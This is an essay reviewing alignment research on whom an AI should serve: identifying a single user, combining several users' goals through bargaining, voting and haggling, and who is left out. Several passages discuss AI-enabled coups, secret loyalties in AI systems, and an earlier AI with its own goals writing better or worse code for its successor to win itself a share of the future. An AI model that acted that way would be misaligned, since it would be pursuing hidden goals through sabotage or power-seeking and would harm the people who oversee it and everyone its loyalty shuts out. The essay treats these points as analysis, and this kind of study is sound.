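Obeying a user isn't the same as imitating her. Suppose Ana, in a burst of enthusiasm, tells an assistant to put her savings into a friend's new company. An assistant that obeys her makes the transfer. An AI that copies her does whatever she would do at the keyboard, and today she would probably make the transfer too. A superimitator might conclude that she mainly wants a secure old age and leave the money where it is.

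Obedience requires much less knowledge of Ana, and mistakes about who she is are easier to correct. If Ben uses her account for an afternoon, an obedient assistant follows his instructions only during that time, but COSI keeps pursuing his goals if it identifies him as the user. Roles are also meant to change hands, so when Ana goes on holiday and Ben takes over her work, the company wants the assistant to follow him.

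Defining the user by role excludes the mathematician and the alien civilisation, since neither sends messages, and the dog is unlikely to send any that make sense. It does much less to exclude other AIs, because an AI that hands out a task can write in the user's place as easily as a person can. If an assistant can write to its own user channel, it or one of its sub-agents can become the user.

A credential limits the role to someone who can prove their identity. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose "identity binding", in which a system first authenticates a legal identity, such as a person or a corporation, and then links it to an AI agent or its actions. They compare this to the licence plate that connects a car to its driver. The link can apply to one instance of an agent, meaning a running copy with a particular user, memory and set of tools, because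 two copies of the same model may serve different people.

The identity doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only for legal action, or just confirm that some real person is responsible. Chan and colleagues expect identification to help scam victims trace the agent behind a phone call, make it harder for one person to pose as many, and give courts evidence of whom an agent represented when it signed a contract.

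All this is meant to let outsiders identify whom an agent acts for. It doesn't determine whom the agent should obey, though the agent could check the same records before accepting an instruction. That would help it screen out instructions from other AIs, which aren't currently legal entities. But the records might not identify a single human to serve, because a corporation can also hold a legal identity. Chan and colleagues point out that the employee who uses an agent, the manager who reviews its work and the company that employs them could all share responsibility for it.

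Credentials also have well-known weaknesses. Chan and colleagues note that many services already require a login, and that whatever an agent does there counts by default as the user's action, so the login doesn't show whether Ana or her agent is acting. It also doesn't rule out Ben, who may know Ana's password. Some accounts lead only to a pseudonym, people can strip identifying data from a message, and there is no comparable system for agents that deal with each other. Chan and colleagues offer their ideas as directions for research, and some would be of little use until many organisations adopted them.

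A credential can tell Ana from Ben when both are at the terminal, which closeness alone can't do. COSI's designers could use a credential to check who enters the room on Monday morning, then leave the AI to identify that person by cause and effect. The table compares the four methods.

| Candidate | Cause and effect (COSI) | Construction | Data | Role or credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's descendants | Excluded if the designers keep the precursor test | Excluded unless one takes over the controls | Excluded if the search finds the original record | Can become the user by sending messages in the role |
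| Other AIs | Excluded only by a classifier or a disconnected network | Excluded unless one answers for the human | Excluded unless one helps to write the record | Can hold the role, though a check of legal identity would help |
| Simulators | Excluded only if an unproved conjecture holds | Not considered | Can forge the record | Not considered |
| Distant aliens | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded unless they forge the record | Excluded |
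| Animals | Probably excluded, more safely if they are outside the room | Excluded unless one touches the controls | Excluded unless one touches the keyboard | Excluded in practice |
| Past humans | Excluded, except perhaps someone who tested the AI and died | Excluded | Excluded unless they wrote the record | Excluded unless someone uses their account |
| Another person in the building | Excluded if kept away at the start | Excluded if kept away from the controls permanently | Excluded if kept away while Ana writes | Excluded if unable to use Ana's account |

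## From one user to many, and who is left out

Each of these methods picks out one person, or a role that one person usually holds at a time. Kosoy calls the single user a simplifying assumption. It simplifies the problem because Ana, whose wishes often conflict, settles the conflicts whenever she makes a choice, so the AI can look for one utility function behind her policy. Ana and Ben have no such joint policy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats as separate the claims that an AI with one principal should satisfy that person's preferences as far as it can, and that an AI with several principals should satisfy their aggregate preferences. Testing the second claim requires a definition of "aggregate".

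The assumption also gives the designers a single target to check, since they can ask Ana whether the AI has understood her. With two users, Ben could complain that the AI favours Ana even if it understood both of them perfectly, and no further fact about either of them would settle the complaint.

Critch and Krueger, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), use the term "single/single delegation" for one human handing a task to one AI system. An institution can also count as the one human if it is united enough for the AI to model it as one person, though they don't settle when that is so. They say most technical safety research has concentrated on this case, which they find understandable because getting an AI to do what even one person wants is still hard, but they think focusing entirely on it can be misleading.

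Their reason is what they call the multiplicity thesis. Soon after one person can delegate effectively to a powerful AI, other people will have incentives to share control of it or copy it. Outsiders will want a share because the system can do so much. Its creators, who perhaps never planned for success, may disagree over how to use it. They can also sell copies, and rivals who see what it does can build their own.

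Under COSI, only the AI's early history determines its user, so latecomers couldn't buy or vote their way in. People would instead struggle over who is present during that early period.

It may be possible to leave all this until later. Critch and Krueger describe an optimistic view in which people coordinate without special technology, as they did when they banned ozone-damaging chemicals 14 years after discovering the problem. A pessimist can point to the 2010 stock market "flash crash", to which competing firms' trading programs contributed. Critch and Krueger don't predict which view will prove right, but they recommend working on the technical problems in advance. Kosoy agrees that serving several users is an important problem and thinks it reasonable to solve the case of one user first. That order makes sense if the solution for one user extends to many without much rebuilding, but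 parts of COSI rely on there being only one user.

### Admitting a group

Suppose the designers want the AI to serve both Ana and Ben. Lowering the threshold of closeness until Ben qualifies would also admit the dog, because in the earlier table of the first ten minutes, Ana scored 40 bits, the dog 8 and Ben 5. To include Ben without the dog, the designers would have to seat Ben at the terminal and remove the dog.

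They would also have to change the rule that discards any hypothesis with more than one user. That rule protects Ana from a simulator who also has a tight loop with the AI. An AI that accepts groups of any size would accept Ana, Ben and the simulator as a group of three and work for all of them.

Requiring exactly two users restores most of the protection, because a hypothesis that adds a third user is again ruled out. But if Ben spends the first ten minutes on the phone, Ana and the simulator can count as the two users, and the requirement doesn't rule that hypothesis out.

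A dozen people might each have a short, tight loop with the same machine in its first minutes, but eight billion can't. To make the AI serve all of humanity, its designers would need a criterion other than closeness. PreDCA's criterion was to serve every human precursor, but it depended on a classifier that nobody knows how to build. Alternatively, the designers could keep the single-user design, in which the AI serves Ana alone, and rely on her concern for everybody else.

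### Combining two people's goals

Once the AI has identified its users, it needs a rule for combining what they want. Suppose Ana wants her novel finished and Ben wants to build a boat. The AI has four plans to choose from. The figures are invented.

| Plan | Worth to Ana | Worth to Ben | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the novel | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Mostly the novel | 19 | 7 | 26 | 133 |
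| Shared time | 14 | 11 | 25 | 154 |
| Only the boat | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Adding up utilities favours "mostly the novel". A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives a strong reason to add them up, and *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies it to an AI that serves a group. The theorem assumes that the AI and each person satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, that the AI prefers one option to another whenever everybody does, and that there is at least one pair of options that everybody ranks the same way. Under these assumptions, the AI must maximise a weighted sum of the people's utilities.

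Neither the theorem nor Ben's behaviour determines the weights. If all his figures were ten times as large, he would make the same choices, but "only the boat" would win with a sum of 200.

The designers could normalise each person's figures, for instance by rescaling them so that the worst plan counts as 0 and the best as 20. The figures in the table already have that form. But suppose the AI could also burn down Ben's house, which is worth 0 to Ana and −180 to Ben. Nobody would choose that plan, but listing it changes Ben's scale. His four figures become 18, 18.7, 19.1 and 20, because the differences between the other plans are small compared with losing his house. "Only the novel" now wins, by 38 to 37.7, so Ben gets no boat because a plan he dreads was added to the list.

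Nash bargaining, which Kosoy suggests for reconciling possible users across hypotheses, avoids the problem of scale. It maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. If both would get 0, it selects "shared time". But a better fallback shifts the result in a person's favour, so the person who needs the AI less gets more from it. If Ana could finish the novel alone to a standard worth 12, her gain from "shared time" would be only 2, and the product would be 2 × 11 = 22. Nash bargaining would then select "mostly the novel", which would give each of them a gain of 7, for a product of 49.

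Choosing the fallback for a large group is a separate problem. Kosoy considers setting each person's fallback at the worst that everyone else could do to them, but rejects this as an unhealthy place to start. She also considers using a world without people as the fallback, but then a single person who prefers that world can block every improvement, because any other outcome is worse for that person.

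She proposes to build the fallback up from smaller groups. For each member of a group, the AI works out the best outcome for every smaller group that leaves one member out, and takes whichever of these outcomes is worst for the person in question. Her example has n selfish people, who each want only to exist, and one misanthrope who wants as few people as possible to exist. Bargaining from this fallback gives each selfish person a probability of existing of:

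n / (n + 1)

With 99 selfish people, that is 99 percent, so one misanthrope can't force large concessions from the group. It falls to 50 percent with only one selfish person, which seems a lot to concede to somebody who wants the other person gone.

Kosoy also worries about people whom millions of others would like to hurt. She has sketched a fix with two rounds of bargaining. In the first round, the AI alters each person's utility function to assume that everyone else's experiences are already as that person would like them to be, so wishes about how other people should live have no effect. The outcome becomes the fallback for a second round, which uses the real utility functions. This requires a clear way to separate one person's experiences from another's, and she expects a rigorous treatment to need some version of her physicalist framework.

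### Voting and haggling

Voting doesn't compare people's utilities, because it uses only their rankings. One voting method, the maximal lottery, picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that no other option would on average get more votes than the pick in a head-to-head vote. Suppose Ana ranks A over B over C, Ben ranks B over C over A, and Zoe ranks C over A over B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No option beats both of the others, so the maximal lottery gives each a one-in-three chance.

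*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes maximal lotteries as an alternative to the usual way of training language models on human feedback. It proves that some existing training methods, which treat preference learning as a game, already reproduce maximal lotteries. In controlled experiments, models trained this way reflected people's combined preferences better than models trained the standard way. *Adaptive Preference Aggregation* (2025) gives a method for finding such lotteries online, which could be used in recommender systems as well as language models. Kosoy listed a maximal lottery as an option for PreDCA, with each hypothesis voting in proportion to its weight.

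The rule doesn't help Ana and Ben because they rank the four plans in opposite orders. Every pair of plans ties at one vote each, so any lottery over the four is maximal. If Zoe joins them and shares Ben's ranking, "only the boat" beats every other plan by two votes to one, and Ana gets nothing, however much the novel means to her.

The users, or programs that represent them, could also settle the matter through repeated interaction. Hanna Gabor describes such a process in *Infra-Bayesian haggling* (2024), which develops an idea of Kosoy's. Each player has a set of hypotheses about how the others will behave. She picks the one under which she could gain the most, plays the best response to it until events refute it, and then moves on to the next best one. In effect, everyone starts with high demands and gradually lowers them.

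In the example, Ana and Ben both start by demanding 20. If they lower their demands at the same rate, both demands can first be met at about 12 each, by following "shared time" for seven weeks in eight and working only on the boat in the eighth. If Ben instead comes down three points for every one that Ana does, they settle when she demands 16 and he demands 8. The more stubborn player does better, so an AI that used haggling as its standard of fairness would reward stubbornness.

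Gabor proves that a player who uses this method eventually does at least as well as guaranteed by any true hypothesis in her set. Gabor can only conjecture what happens when everyone uses it. With two players, Gabor expects either a nearly Pareto-efficient outcome, meaning that neither could do much better without the other doing worse, or one where a player gets only what she could have guaranteed herself. With three or more, two players can lock in a deal that excludes the third. In one of Gabor's examples, the players end up with an arrangement they could have improved without making anyone worse off.

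The method also assumes that players can recover from failed experiments, which may not hold when people are deciding what a superhuman AI should do. Kosoy, who supervised the work, lists agreement among users as a possible application of it. She also says the argument is informal and that nobody has yet stated even a rigorous conjecture.

### Why users might mislead the AI

With one user, the person and the AI want the same thing, so she has every reason to show it what she wants. Several users compete for its help. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extend the assistance game to this case. Each human first demonstrates what she likes, and the robot then acts for the group. A human's total reward is:

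U = α · (value of her own demonstration) + (1 − α) · (value to her of what the robot does)

The number α is the weight of the demonstration phase. When α is small, the demonstration is little more than a way to influence the robot.

They call a mechanism straightforward if every human has a strategy that is best for her whatever the others do. Their main result adapts Allan Gibbard's theorem about voting. If α is small enough, the only straightforward deterministic mechanisms are those that allow just two possible outcomes and those that let a single human choose the outcome. With a single user, COSI is of the second kind, so assuming a single user avoids a problem that, by the theorem, no rule can remove in general.

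They also looked for the problem in a small simulation, in which two humans each demonstrated a route through a 5-by-6 grid. The robot pooled the two routes and inferred one set of preferences from them. The second human valued two of the grid's three features. When the first human valued only one of those two, the second did best by demonstrating honestly. When the first valued only the third feature, the best response the researchers' program could find was a dishonest route.

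The program works by overcompensation. If Ana wants the average demonstration to spend 60 percent of its time on some feature, and Ben's demonstration spends 20 percent, hers should spend 100 percent.

Lying becomes less attractive when it has a cost. In another version of the game, each human takes T turns at choosing an option and receives its value every time, and afterwards the robot chooses once for everybody. Fickinger and colleagues prove that choosing one's true favourite less than a fraction γ of the time is always worse than complete honesty if:

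T > R / ((1 − γ) · Δ)

R is the value of the person's favourite option, and Δ is the gap between it and the value of her second choice. If Ana's favourite is worth 0.6 and her second choice 0.4, then with more than 30 turns she never gains by being honest less than 90 percent of the time.

But even if people honestly choose their favourites, the robot may not find the best option for the group. Suppose option A is worth 0.6 to Ana and nothing to Ben, option B is worth 0.6 to Ben and nothing to Ana, and option C is worth 0.4 to each. C is best for the two of them together, but neither ever chooses it, so the robot never learns its value. The paper proves that a robot of this kind can keep losing value at a constant rate for as long as it runs, even with honest humans who never make mistakes. It also describes a mechanism that carries out a person's choice only the first time she makes it.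 This prompts people to reveal their whole ranking, which reduces the possible loss but doesn't eliminate it.

In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) find that people's work straightforwardly reveals their preferences if their own actions earn a large enough share of the total reward. This is much more encouraging for a robot that helps in a workshop than for a superhuman AI, because the more the AI can do, the smaller the share that people earn themselves.

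COSI might avoid the problem because it infers goals from each user's whole policy instead of asking for a demonstration. If Ben would exaggerate his love of boats to get more help, that tendency is part of his policy, and a good inference would treat it as a tactic. Kosoy suggests learning from data that the AI's incentives haven't affected, but asks whether such data contain enough information. She also suggests giving each user an AI lawyer to argue for them, so that skilled negotiators have no advantage. She concedes that this isn't very satisfactory, since the lawyers would have the same reasons to exaggerate as their clients.

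### Letting the AI arrange cooperation

In a footnote to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy suggests that people may not need to work out how to extend the method to groups. She speculates that the AI itself could arrange superrational cooperation among all the agents who could affect the creation of "this or similar AI".

An AI whose only user is Ana might still look after Ben, because her interests require it. Ben could have cancelled the project last spring, and he would have had a reason to if he had expected the AI to ignore him. An AI is more likely to exist if it gives people like Ben something in return for letting the project continue, and Ana wants it to exist.

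The group in the footnote includes every precursor and probably other agents too, because an agent can affect the AI's creation without being able to prevent it. It therefore includes the mathematician and the earlier AI, which Kosoy's exclusions were meant to keep out. It could also include the simulator and people at other firms who work on similar systems.

Some of them would have little claim. This kind of deal needs an agent whose choice depends on what it expects the AI to do. The mathematician published without considering how an AI might repay the favour, so the AI gains nothing by repaying it. The same is true of the dog, and of nearly everyone who died before people could imagine such machines.

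The earlier AI is in a much stronger position. It may understand what it is helping to build, predict how the new system will behave, and write better or worse code accordingly. If its goals are the same as Ana's, the deal adds nothing. If it has goals of its own, the deal gives it a share of the future, and excluding other AIs then has little effect.

This kind of cooperation favors people with leverage. Ben would get something because he could have stopped the project, while a stranger with no influence over it would get only what Ana chose to give. A saboteur who had threatened the project might even do better than a loyal colleague. Kosoy would presumably want the AI to refuse threats, but the one-sentence footnote doesn't specify how the AI would tell a threat from a fair offer.

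### One person with a superhuman agent

The obvious political objection to a single user is that it gives one person enormous power. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains why AI makes this danger worse. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. AI systems loyal to one person could replace them and remove that check. The report also warns of secret loyalties built into an AI, and of small groups with exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

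COSI with one user is a design for an AI loyal to one person. The design includes no rule against seizing power, so the AI would refrain only if the user's goals or the practical risks counted against doing so.

One reply is that Ana is a decent person whose goals include other people's welfare. How much that helps depends on both her kindness and the shape of her utility function. Suppose she puts 99 percent of the weight on her own projects and 1 percent on everybody else. If each extra unit of resources is worth as much to her as the last, the AI should spend everything on her projects. If returns diminish so that utility grows with the logarithm of resources, it should spend 99 percent on her projects and 1 percent on everybody else. With a superhuman AI, that 1 percent might make everyone else rich, but they would still depend on Ana's generosity.

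Even if the designers choose Ana carefully, perhaps by public vote, and have her swear to serve everybody, the AI will pursue her actual goals. Her oath binds it only as far as she cares about keeping oaths, and the people who chose her can't see her utility function. If the AI discovers that Ana is more selfish than she or anyone else thought, it will be selfish on her behalf.

Kosoy wants any eventual arrangement for many users to be acceptable to the vast majority of people and to key stakeholders. By acceptable, she means that it is far better than an unaligned AI and that improving on it wouldn't be worth a war or an AI race. As a minimum, she imagines the AI giving each person a private utopia, as separate from the others as that person likes. She doesn't defend rule by one person, but her conditions apply to a later solution. A developer who had a working single-user system and feared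 that a rival was close behind would have a strong reason to switch it on without waiting for that solution.

Adding users reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because five company directors who bargain fairly with one another could still shut out everybody else. Splitting control also creates problems if it leads to deadlock, or if the factions compete to build separate AIs. The strongest case for starting with one user is probably that it makes a good research problem, and the case for ever deploying a single-user system is much weaker.

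### Being copied and being cared about

An agent whom the AI doesn't imitate can still do very well. If Ana loves her dog, the AI will find the dog a good vet. If the AI superimitated the dog instead, it would use superhuman skill to pursue whatever the dog pursues, which might be bad for everyone else in the building and in the long run even for the dog. The AI doesn't take on the goals of excluded agents as its own, so their welfare depends on how much the users care about them. Leaving them out is fair only if the users care enough.

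*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV; Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known proposal to count everybody. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agree. CEV therefore avoids picking out one person, but it assumes that idealised people would agree on enough for the result to be useful.

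*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* questions whether people's values would converge. It argues that education, culture and circumstances largely determine what people value, and compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to have a good hunt and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to settle a question about abstract patterns. A defender can answer that the hunter-gatherer might care about abstract patterns too if he knew more, but nobody has shown how far such convergence would go. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he had published it, partly because it conflated a starting procedure for an AI with a description of a good place to live.

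Somebody also has to decide whose wishes should count at the start. Seth Baum, in *Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence* (2020), calls this the question of standing. He argues that designers can't leave it to the AI, because consulting society requires first settling who belongs to it. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), considers a practical answer in which the AI begins with the adults alive when it starts and lets their extrapolated wishes decide whether to include anyone else. He notes that being left out at the start doesn't mean being disregarded, but warns that if broad agreement is required, an ungenerous minority could block protection for animals or digital minds. Baum's point still applies to this proposal, because the initial group controls who is added later.

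Adrià Moret argues that designers should take direct account of sentient non-humans, including animals and possible future digital minds. The case is strong if the capacity to suffer gives a being a claim on others. Human users may care too little about caged hens, and an AI that serves those users could make cages cheaper and more numerous. The best reply is that CEV makes little sense for a hen, which has no view about how anyone should extrapolate its wishes. That is a good reason not to imitate hens, but it doesn't excuse ignoring their pain. Designers could instead give the AI a fixed duty not to cause suffering, whatever its users want, but they would have to define suffering precisely, which is the kind of work that inferring values from people was supposed to avoid.

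If some other AIs have interests, leaving them all out could be a grave wrong. But people can manufacture AIs, so a rule that gave each one a vote would let whoever owned the most computers decide the outcome. Kosoy's framework treats identical copies as one agent, which stops people from gaining votes by copying an AI, but not from producing a million AIs that differ slightly and all want the same thing. It seems more sensible to protect such minds from harm than to let each new one add its goals to the total.

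The dead can't suffer from what the AI does, but people still take their wishes seriously by carrying out wills, keeping deathbed promises and looking after graves. If Ana's wishes about the world after her death matter, it's hard to see why the mathematician's should be ignored just because he or she died first.

For the case of many users, Kosoy proposes counting the people alive when the AI launches, because the AI can identify them reliably and the project needs only their consent. The first reason has some merit, since almost everything about most of the dead is lost. The second explains why the living are able to exclude the dead, but it doesn't show that doing so is fair.

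A better argument for the living is that the dead outnumber them by more than ten to one, so equal votes could let people who took slavery for granted outvote everyone alive today. Extrapolation might change the views of the dead, but the living would be risking their future on that. The living can honour particular wishes of the dead without giving them a say in everything else, roughly as wills already do.

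Kosoy's answer also leaves out people who aren't born yet, though they will have to live with the result. She points out that if today's users want future people to do well, the AI will make sure they do. But she acknowledges that users who refuse to share their bargaining power with later generations could keep it permanently. If a tenth of the users refused, they would keep about a tenth of the power, which she considers acceptable in exchange for their consent.
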